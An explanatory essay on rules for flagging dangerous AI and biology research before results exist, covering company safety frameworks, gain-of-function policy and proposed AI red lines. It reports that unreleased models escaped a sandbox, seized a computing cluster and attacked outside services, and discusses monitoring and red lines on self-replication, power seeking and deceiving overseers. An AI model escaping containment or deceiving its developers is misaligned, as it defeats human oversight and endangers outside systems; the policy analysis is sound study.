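# Criteria for Flagging Dangerous AI Research Before Results Exist

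## What does it mean to flag research before its results exist?

An advance test is a rule for deciding, before any results exist, whether a piece of research needs review or restriction. Biologists have worked under such rules for years. Some researchers and politicians now want them for artificial intelligence, chiefly for work on systems that improve themselves, act for long periods without supervision, or deceive people. Research that meets an advance test is flagged, which means that it needs further action but isn't necessarily dangerous.

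Suppose a team proposes to study AI systems that rewrite their own training code, the program that sets what a model practises on, how its answers are scored, and how its internal numbers change in response. The team would let a model propose changes to this program, train a successor with the changed version, and see whether the successor proposes better changes than the first model did. A reviewer must decide what to do with the proposal, which is a few pages long, before anyone has run an experiment. The improvement may stop after one round, which would be reassuring and worth knowing. The work may also produce a method that lets any well-equipped laboratory develop AI systems faster than it can check them. The reviewer cannot tell which from the proposal, and the team probably can't either.

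### What a rule attaches to, and what a flag triggers

A rule for this case could apply to a research direction, a project, a trained model or a publication. A research direction is a line of work with a shared goal or method, which here means anyone's attempt to have AI systems change their own training. A rule at that level is easy to announce, but it may also cover an engineer who asks a model to tidy up a training script. Under a rule about projects, the reviewer examines only this proposal, checking how large the model is, whether its machines can reach the internet and who can stop the run. A rule about trained models applies once the team has produced one that somebody can test. A rule about publication applies when the team wants to release its paper, its code or the model itself.

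In the 1990s, the US State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, that the source code of his encryption program was a munition and that he needed an export licence to publish it internationally. A federal court sided with Bernstein in 1996. The department was applying a rule about publication, so the program already existed and officials could read it. Only rules about research directions and projects are advance tests in the full sense, because reviewers applying them have no results to look at.

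The consequences of a flag vary just as much. Under monitoring, the team carries on while somebody records what the system changed and how quickly its successors improved. Under review, a person outside the team reads the plan before work starts, and may well approve it unchanged. Conditions let the work go ahead in an altered form, say with a small model on isolated machines and an agreement to stop if the successors improve faster than a stated rate. A ban stops the work. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed something between conditions and a ban. Once automated AI research passed a preset threshold, companies would get incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest activities into safety work or into spreading the use of existing AI.

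Whether a test is too broad depends on which of these consequences follows from a flag. A test that flags a lot of harmless work might be reasonable if each flag takes a team an afternoon of paperwork, but it would be intolerable if each flag closed a project.

### How company safety frameworks differ

The large AI companies already publish rules about dangerous AI, but most of their thresholds concern existing models rather than proposed research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, defines its thresholds in terms of "AI systems" with some ability or role. One is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns automated research. Anthropic will treat that threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at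 competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. The word "expects" allows a prediction about AI's effect on the pace of progress, but the threshold doesn't require one about any particular research proposal.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works similarly. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, frameworks of this type served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. IFP points out that the two state laws cover models used only internally but require no disclosures specific to automated AI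 research.

The team with the self-rewriting proposal could therefore start work without crossing any of these thresholds, unless its starting model has already crossed one.

Waiting until a model exists lets people test it, but the answer may still be unclear. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's then-current threshold for automated AI research. The company added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A reviewer with only a proposal has less evidence and must judge something further in the future.

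In 2026 OpenAI started making some of its decisions earlier. In July several of its unreleased models broke out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence from smaller ones. That decision concerned training that had not happened yet, but the evidence behind it came from models that had already misbehaved or shown worrying skill.

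The company went further on 28 September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* holds that structured safety documentation should be a requirement before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.) 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, set out the procedure, which applies to starting a run as well as continuing one:

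- The documentation covers the training methods meant to keep the model's behaviour in line, the sandbox, and live monitoring.
- A colleague then writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders review the result, and each of them can veto the run.
- If a priority alert goes unanswered during training, the run pauses automatically.

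OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published them. They are the closest thing to an advance test in the company frameworks described here, since the team has to make its case before the run begins and one person with doubts can stop it. But they apply to large training runs, so the imaginary team could do its first experiments on a small model without being subject to them. The documentation also mostly concerns whether the company can keep the model aligned, contain it and monitor it, and a run could pass on all three while producing a method that would be dangerous if others used it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, has the same emphasis, and its heading for the research stage is about containing models in sandboxes.

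### The case for acting early, and the case against

Testing a model is much easier than judging a proposal, but one reason not to wait for results is that nobody can withdraw knowledge once it has spread. The US government classed cryptography as a munition in 1954. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman nevertheless published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. By the 1990s activists were printing encryption algorithms on T-shirts, and in 2000 the Clinton administration lifted most export limits on retail and open-source encryption software. This episode is evidence that ideas are hard to call back. It doesn't show that these particular ideas did harm, and much of the knowledge proved useful, including for online commerce, which needs it. A working method for self-improving training would be just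 as hard to call back. Even if the team that developed it published nothing, its members could take the method to their next employer.

Another reason is that a dangerous model has to be guarded for as long as it exists, while a model that nobody trains needs no protection. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Its owner has to guard it against thieves and, as has been visible since July, against the model's own attempts to get out. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither attackers backed by a leading state nor malicious insiders, up to and including the company's chief executive, could do catastrophic harm by stealing the weights. Anthropic presents this as a standard for the whole industry and declines to promise to meet it alone. Monitoring already takes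 roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use when they run, according to OpenAI.

However, people know least about a technology at the start. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they don't know enough about the harm it will do to justify controlling it. Later they do know, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (p. 19, quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that control becomes harder because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and some of them then have reasons to keep it going. In the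 imaginary case, one reviewer's refusal stops the work today, but if self-rewriting training proves profitable, whole companies may depend on it some years later.

Collingridge's dilemma applies somewhat differently to AI research. He was concerned with technologies that become hard to control gradually, through competition, long lead times and scale. A research result can spread beyond control in an afternoon once someone posts it, so late control is harder for knowledge than for machines. Early prediction may be easier, because research proceeds in steps, and a reviewer who allows one small experiment does not have to foresee where the whole programme will end.

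Collingridge advised people deciding under ignorance to prefer decisions they can later reverse or correct, rather than rely on better forecasting. This gives regulators a reason to refuse research, since they can lift a refusal but nobody can recall a publication. Bans can also become hard to reverse, though, because the statute and the agency that enforces it acquire defenders, and a research team that has scattered is hard to put back together. Collingridge's advice therefore seems to fit conditions and step-by-step approval better than a permanent ban or leaving the team alone.

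### Two ways to be wrong

Whatever test the reviewer applies, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The research is in fact dangerous | The research is in fact harmless or beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| The test flags it | Correct flag: someone can act before the harm | False positive: the team loses time, or the whole project, for nothing |
| The test lets it through | False negative: dangerous work goes ahead unexamined | Correct pass: the team works undisturbed |

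False positives are harder to discover than false negatives. If the reviewer bans the self-rewriting project and it would have been harmless, nobody finds out, because nobody runs the experiment. A dangerous project that the reviewer fails to flag can cause a visible incident. Officials who are held responsible for visible mistakes will therefore be tempted to flag too much. Monitoring flagged research or attaching conditions to it produces better evidence than a ban, because the research still happens and its results help show whether the flag was right.

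The table doesn't show how many proposals fall in each column, which depends on the base rate, the share of research under review that is actually dangerous. If the base rate is very low, almost every proposal is harmless and belongs in the right-hand column. Even a test that seldom misjudges a harmless project may then raise more false alarms than correct flags.

It is also not always clear which column a project belongs in. A training method may be harmless in a university group that cannot afford to use it at scale, but dangerous in a company that can. "In fact dangerous" therefore has to mean dangerous given who will get hold of the result and what safeguards they have.

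The side that bears the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about research that nobody has done yet is normally inconclusive, so who bears the burden can matter more than the wording of the test. Given the same proposal and the same facts, the self-rewriting team will probably not get to start if it has to show that its project is safe, but it probably will if the reviewer has to show that the project is dangerous.

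### Why the question became political in 2026

In July 2026, the month of the OpenAI breakout, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that the companies are close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would carry serious risks. IFP found empirical support for the first claim. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had estimated full automation by 2028, and the length of the software tasks that models can complete was doubling about every seven months. But independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in overall capabilities as of August. IFP judged that the claim about risk rested more on qualitative argument but was serious enough to justify preparing. In September,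 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Representative Ro Khanna (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*) and a California state senator (KTVU, 2026, *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills*) made proposals aimed at self-improving AI itself. IFP listed as unresolved which AI research activities any "pacing" should cover.

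## How does biology decide which experiments are too dangerous to run?

Biology has the longest record of testing whether experiments are too dangerous before they are run, and scientists wrote the first tests for themselves. In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). Nobody knew, for example, whether a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could spread among people. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They concluded that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, but that a few kinds of experiment should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines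 based on these conclusions in 1976 and loosened them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen. Updated versions still apply, though a draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace them with rules covering all biohazards and fewer administrative requirements for low-risk research.

A rule like Asilomar's requires only modest foresight from reviewers. They estimate the worst an organism could do and choose a laboratory secure enough to contain it, and they can relax the conditions later if they prove too strict. But a secure laboratory doesn't help when the danger comes from a published method.

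### Mousepox and the list of seven experiments

In 2001 the Australian researchers Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues reported that they had unintentionally made mousepox, a relative of smallpox that doesn't infect people, more deadly. They wanted to use the virus to carry a contagious contraceptive that would control plagues of mice. To strengthen the immune response, they added a gene for interleukin-4, one of the immune system's signalling molecules. The altered virus instead shut down part of the mice's defence against viruses. It killed mice from a strain that normally resists mousepox, and even some vaccinated mice. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, the result raised the concern that terrorists could use the same technique to make more virulent smallpox, including strains that resist vaccines.

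The mousepox experiment was a false negative, because nobody flagged it before it produced a dangerous result. Later in 2001, two immunologists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued in the same journal that earlier findings about interleukin-4 made the result predictable. If they were right, a reviewer with the right expertise might have flagged the experiment. But the team was not trying to make a deadlier virus, so it had little reason to look for such a reviewer.

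In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed that specialists review seven kinds of experiment before anyone carried them out. These "experiments of concern" would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent or more transmissible, change which hosts it infects, help it escape detection, or make it easier to use as a weapon. Most later US rules have kept some version of this list. The list covers experiments based on what they might produce, whatever the organism, so reviewers have to predict an experiment's outcome to apply it.

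The US government adopted its first policy of this type in March 2012 and added a companion for research institutions in 2014. Both covered dual-use research of concern, meaning research whose knowledge or products somebody could readily misuse to do serious harm. As GAO describes them, the policies applied to 15 named agents and toxins and to seven experimental effects. If a project used a listed agent or toxin and its investigators could reasonably anticipate one of the effects, reviewers decided whether the project was of concern. If it was, the institution had to write a plan for reducing the risk. Mousepox was not among the 15, so Jackson and Ramshaw's project would have passed this test too.

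### A late flag for bird flu

The 2012 policy followed an uproar over two studies of H5N1 bird flu, a virus that sometimes infects people but doesn't pass easily between them. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways are similar to ours. The NIH funded both teams, but a federal advisory board examined the danger only in late 2011, when the manuscripts were ready to publish. The board at first asked the journals to leave out key details. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* describes the year-long halt to H5N1 research that followed. The board later changed its mind, and both papers came out in 2012.

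This flag came late because no rule made anyone responsible for checking the teams' plans for danger. Both teams had set out to learn whether H5N1 could become airborne in mammals, so a reviewer could have raised the question before the first ferret fell ill.

In October 2014 the U.S. government went further and stopped funding some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a biological agent new or enhanced properties. The pause covered work that would make influenza viruses or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS cause worse disease or spread more easily among mammals through respiratory droplets, according to CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*. Critics of NIH cite a case they think the pause missed. In 2016 EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit with an NIH grant, reported that its Chinese partners had built hybrid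 SARS-like viruses, and it proposed testing how well they could infect. NIH managers sent the plan to an internal committee, which let the work proceed despite concerns, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group, and nobody has shown that these experiments harmed anyone, so this is at most a contested example.

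The pause ended in 2017, when the health department, NIH's parent, adopted a framework for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight", usually called P3CO. The framework set a high threshold: a project needed the department's review if investigators expected it to create, transfer or use an enhanced version of a pathogen that was already likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. In May 2024 the White House merged this framework and the dual-use policies into a single policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Universities had prepared for the new policy, but on 5 May President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). The replacement arrived more than ten months after that deadline.

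### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The new rules, dated 20 July 2026, are in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They bar federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which has to satisfy two conditions. The first is a link to at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. disrupting useful immunity to it, or making a vaccine against it less effective
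3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

These are close to the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The main change is that the list of 15 agents is gone. A "biological agent" is now any microorganism or infectious material, or any component of one, that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage materials. On its face, this definition includes bread mould and many bacteria into which microbiologists routinely insert drug-resistance genes to see which cells have taken up new DNA.

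The policy prohibits research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes, and each term covers different projects. "Seeks" would cover the H5N1 studies, because their plans included that aim. "Has a substantial risk of achieving" requires a forecast, and might have covered the mousepox experiment if the reviewers had known what Müllbacher and Lobigs knew. "Achieves" applies only once there is a result, so it serves as a backstop rather than an advance test. Investigators who find that their work may meet the definition must halt immediately and notify their institution and funder within 24 hours.

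The second condition is that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The government's example for public health is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Dangerous information also counts, which matters for a case like mousepox, where the threat to people came from what the paper might teach somebody working on smallpox. Because the list of outcomes is so broad, this is the main condition that should exclude harmless research, such as the bread mould work. But the government doesn't specify how likely the consequences must be to meet the "could" standard. It says in a footnote that reviewers should weigh any contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm, but doesn't explain how.

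Research that might lead to one of the outcomes, but falls short of the prohibition, is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it after an independent review. An outcome counts as a potential one if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would think it technically possible but highly unlikely. Research is therefore allowed without this review if the outcome is highly unlikely, reviewed if the likelihood is non-trivial, and banned if the likelihood is substantial. The policy doesn't define "substantial", so the boundary between a review and a ban is the vaguest part of the scheme. A team under review must also submit a risk mitigation plan. The policy's definition of this document excludes plans for carrying out even potential dangerous research, although the policy's main table permits such research after review. Presumably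 the drafters meant that the team must change the experiment until the danger is gone.

The policy is more lenient toward purely computational work. A scientist may build models and software, and use them to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. This line is clear and easy to check, but a design file for a dangerous virus may itself be the kind of information the second condition is meant to cover. In the meantime, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

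### From a scientist's signature to an audit

Suppose a microbiologist wants to find out which mutations let the tuberculosis bacterium survive a new antibiotic. Before applying for federal money, she must first decide for herself whether her project is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and attest to her answer in writing. If she thinks it may qualify, she prepares an initial analysis of risks and benefits with her university's review committee, which has at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no stake in the project. A designated official at the university certifies that the application is accurate.

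The funding agency then checks her answer and can flag a project that she did not. If the agency wants to fund a flagged project, she and the committee write a full assessment and a mitigation plan. These go to a single review board for the whole government, whose members are to include microbiologists and specialists in law enforcement and national security. The board should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 for work tied to a declared emergency or critical to national security. The agency makes the final decision. After that, she must keep re-evaluating the work, and the university committee reviews it at least once a year.

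If she answers no and the agency agrees, the project skips the board. Each year the board may, but does not have to, randomly audit up to 25% of the negative attestations. Auditing a random sample of the projects that passed is one of the few ways to estimate how many dangerous ones a test misses. No published figure from the earlier policies allows such an estimate.

A scientist who falsely answers no, or who fails to recognise and report dangerous work that she didn't anticipate, may lose her funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years, and so may her university. Nobody is penalised for flagging harmless research, but a scientist who flags her own project faces extra paperwork and perhaps a three-month wait. She can avoid both risks by studying something else, and a project that nobody proposes won't appear in any count of false positives.

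### How many projects the tests flagged

Figures on the earlier tests are incomplete. NIH officials told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents and toxins on the dual-use list. Only some of these would have met the definition of dual-use research of concern. The health agencies report how many did to the White House but don't publish the number. GAO recommended that they release more information, and the Department of Health and Human Services neither agreed nor disagreed.

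From 2018 to July 2025, NIH referred only four projects for departmental review under P3CO. The researchers modified or removed parts of three, and the department did not fund the fourth. For two of the four, the reviewers recommended changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, but found no feasible and safer way to answer the same scientific question. Four referrals probably understate the effect of the test, because a committee at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that handled these proposals, could let applicants drop the risky work before it went to the department. The count also can't be used to estimate how many dangerous projects the test missed, since either a narrow definition or a safe field would produce few referrals.

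The number jumped in 2025. The May order contained its own list of dangerous outcomes, and in June NIH announced that it would terminate some foreign projects and suspend the rest of the work that met the order's definition. Grantees had 13 days to report whether their work met it, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. By mid-July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them, and an NIH letter to the White House listed another 172 awards for possible suspension. According to a report in *Science*, which Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) carries in Chinese translation, 40 projects were still on hold in summer 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis.

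Tuberculosis research shows how a list of outcomes can go wrong. Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, persist despite treatment or evade the immune system. Treatment Action Group found that NIH flagged twelve of them under the order's drug-resistance category, and some of that work may fit the category if it is read literally. But specialists don't generally regard the bacterium as a candidate for a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, while the disease already kills about 1.3 million people a year. Some of the other suspended projects studied the antibodies that the immune system uses to fight deadly viruses, and didn't use pathogens directly.

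Some of these flags also went against the advice of NIH's own reviewers. NIAID staff had shortened their list of projects that might fit the definition, but NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list. This restored nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the reviewers had judged safe. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH argued that the staff's task was to find everything that "could potentially" qualify, and that a final decision on each project would follow under the new policy.

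By NIH's account, these were precautionary flags awaiting a proper review, but they are harder to defend because the review did not come quickly. If the staff were right about the studies they had removed, at least roughly a quarter of the suspended awards were false positives. The order produced about ten times as many flags in ten weeks as P3CO had referrals in seven years. This was because the definition was wider and officials were instructed to apply it without using their judgement, not because the research had become ten times more dangerous.

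### A ban on organisms that don't exist

One item in the 2026 policy concerns mirror organisms, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would be a microbe built from the opposite versions. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria both recognise molecules largely by shape, so a mirror bacterium might escape both and spread unchecked. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, made this argument in *Science*. They said nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and they thought the capability was probably at least a decade away.

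The U.S. Government put mirror organisms in a footnote to the first outcome, which is making an agent more harmful. They fit awkwardly there because a mirror microbe would be a new agent rather than a more harmful version of an existing one. The general wording might have missed mirror organisms if the drafters hadn't named them.

Scientists disagree about whether to ban mirror life. No government had legislated against it when *Science* reported on the policy, and some scientists thought it was too early to start, according to Huxiu's translation. The danger is still theoretical, and an overly broad ban could also restrict work on mirror-image molecules, which interest drug developers because the body breaks them down slowly. The case for acting now is that a self-replicating organism would be very hard to recall, and that banning only the organism would disrupt little today because nobody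 yet depends on having one.

It is harder to decide which steps towards a mirror organism the rule should cover. A team that builds a mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, may want it only for making drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. The footnote covers the "creation of mirror organisms" and leaves reviewers to judge intermediate steps like this one.

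### The dispute over the new rules

Even supporters of tighter control are uneasy about the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules on risky pathogen research, thinks the possible ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the *Science* report excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general. She also objects, in Huxiu's translation, that scientists can't necessarily predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. This is a strong argument against penalising people for failing to foresee a "substantial risk". It is weaker against the ban on seeking a dangerous outcome, since scientists do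 know what they are trying to make.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects to the breadth of the categories and the severity of the consequences. In a July 2025 letter, ASM argued that the suspended research already received a high level of scrutiny. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and better training than prohibit work that helps detect, prevent and treat illness, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asks in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

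The policy's defenders respond to Doran that agencies have been reviewing research they themselves want to fund. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, made that argument in the *Wall Street Journal*, and Senator Rand Paul has introduced several bills to create an independent reviewer. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) also presents the explicit prohibition as a first, needed because such research can endanger American lives. The case for an independent board seems stronger than the case for the prohibition because it doesn't depend on how broad the definitions are. A government could have the board while keeping a narrower list.

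The evidence on the harms and benefits of gain-of-function research of concern is inconclusive. In the literature it reviewed, GAO found no illness or outbreak definitively attributed to such research. One of the eight experts it interviewed believed that the research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", and another thought a laboratory accident was possible. Seven of the eight agreed that the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. After more than a decade of argument, specialists still disagree about the value of experiments whose results have been published, so the benefits of experiments that haven't been run will probably be hard to weigh too.

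Much now depends on how the agencies interpret the policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave them 90 days to set up the review board and 120 to publish guidance. Counted from the policy's date, those deadlines fell on 18 October and 17 November. However, another passage allows 180 days for guidance, which would extend that deadline to mid-January 2027. By early December, news coverage had reported neither the board nor the guidance. The suspension lifts only when both exist, so the tuberculosis and antibody projects that NIH stopped in the summer of 2025 are probably still waiting for their first full review.

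## Can a list of harmful outcomes, or a weighing of benefit against harm, sort AI research?

Several researchers have tried to develop a test that flags dangerous AI research in advance, like those used in biology. Some list harmful outcomes and flag any work that might lead to one, as the American biology policies do. Others weigh how much the research would add to safety against how much it would add to danger. A list looks easier to apply, since a reviewer only has to check a proposal against it. Weighing takes more judgement, but it allows for research that is risky and still worth doing.

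### The biology list, reworded for language models

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) adapts the seven effects that a US biosecurity board listed in 2007 to identify dual-use research of concern, rewording each one for large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

| Effect in biology | Version for language models |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Models can produce persuasive disinformation and deepfakes, or strengthen cyberattacks |
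| Disrupts immunity or a vaccine | Models develop faster than countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking software |
| Makes an agent resist treatment or escape detection | Models behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways, with no robust means of control |
| Makes an agent more stable or easier to spread | Models can disguise malicious code, and they generate text faster than people can control its spread |
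| Changes which hosts an agent infects | Models are cheap to copy, so more people can misuse them |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Professions and whole societies come to rely on models |
| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Models develop new abilities that lead to new kinds of harm |

Each item in the left-hand column describes something that one experiment might do to one organism, so most experiments match none of them. Most items in the right-hand column describe language models in general. Suppose one team wants to shrink a translation model to run on a phone and another wants to train a model to break into company networks. The break-in project matches the first item, but the phone project matches the fifth, because it makes a model cheaper to copy and run. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept this consequence and conclude that research on powerful generative AI belongs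 in the dual-use category as a whole. Flagging the whole field catches every dangerous project in it but doesn't help a reviewer choose between the two teams.

They propose narrowing the category by requiring "a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm", because a kitchen knife can kill, yet nobody calls knife-making dual-use research. This requirement would probably exclude the phone translator. But it is hard to demonstrate anything about a system nobody has built, and most of the paper's practical recommendations, such as benchmarks for abuse, independent testing and watermarks, apply to existing models.

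Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues that because AI is difficult to govern, risks should be checked at the start of the research process, through checklists, pre-registration (filing a plan before the work begins) and ethics committees like those in medicine. He sees balancing benefits against risks as a main difficulty in applying dual-use frameworks to AI. His earlier article, *Generative KI und Dual-Use* (2024), helps explain why this balancing is harder for AI than in older fields. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons do harm directly, whereas software can be adapted to both accepted and harmful purposes, and its risk depends on how far its development has progressed. The technical difference between a drone that delivers parcels and one that drops explosives may be negligible. He concludes that assessors have to study a particular technology in a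 particular setting, which a committee can do but a general list can't.

Thilo Hagendorff had already proposed grading the danger rather than ticking boxes. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, used five criteria for knowledge that may be too dangerous to produce or share:

- how much harm it could do
- how soon the harm could come
- how easily people could get hold of the knowledge
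- how much skill they would need
- whether anyone knows about the knowledge or its misuse, or could have foreseen it

These grades would separate the phone translator from the break-in tool much better than the reworded biology list does. However, Hagendorff considered only techniques that were already feasible and deliberately left out speculation about future uses, which is what a test applied before results exist most needs.

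He also meant his criteria mainly for decisions about publication. He distinguished eight grades of availability, from a bare idea through pseudocode (an outline of a program) and trained models to a finished product, and a researcher can stop at any of them. In 2019, for example, the makers of Pluribus, a program that beats professional poker players, published its pseudocode but withheld the full program to protect online poker. Drawing on biology, *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) also treats openness as a continuum and suggests giving access to trusted researchers who agree to specific terms.

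Hagendorff's position is less settled on whether to restrict research itself. He thinks efforts to restrict foundational machine learning research are misguided, because its methods have countless uses. He considers limits reasonable only for very specific applied work, such as synthetic media (machine-made images, video and sound), and thinks even those would undermine scientific freedom. Yet he also writes that researchers have an ethical duty to refrain from doing or publishing research in certain areas, since there may be no "patch" once the knowledge is out. These views are consistent only if somebody can tell foundational research from dangerous applied research in advance.

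### Red lines as outcome lists

A red line is a behaviour, capability or use that a proposal would rule out altogether. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The signatories of their statement included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five items, which it describes as a non-exhaustive list:

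- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** An AI system must not have the ability to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability.
- **Power seeking.** It must not "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Assisting weapon development.** It must not "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
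- **Cyberattacks.** It must not be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- **Deception.** It must not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, by the research group FAR.AI, describes these red lines as prohibitions on developing such systems. If that is right, they could be used to test research in advance. The wording partly supports this reading, because the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid abilities as well as acts. But a reviewer would have to predict which abilities a system will have, and decide what "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" mean. The team from the first section, whose model rewrites its own training code, could reply that a person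 approves every round. IDAIS recognised part of the problem and called for developing ways to measure the lines before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which civil society groups launched at the United Nations in September 2025, has much broader support. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but doesn't name any. As of July 2026, the campaign's FAQ gave ten examples without endorsing them.

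Six of the examples concern how people use AI. They would prohibit:

1. delegating nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions to AI
2. weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear accountability
3. social scoring and mass surveillance
4. systems that deceive users into thinking they are dealing with a human
5. generating child sexual abuse material, or hidden or manipulative interactions with minors
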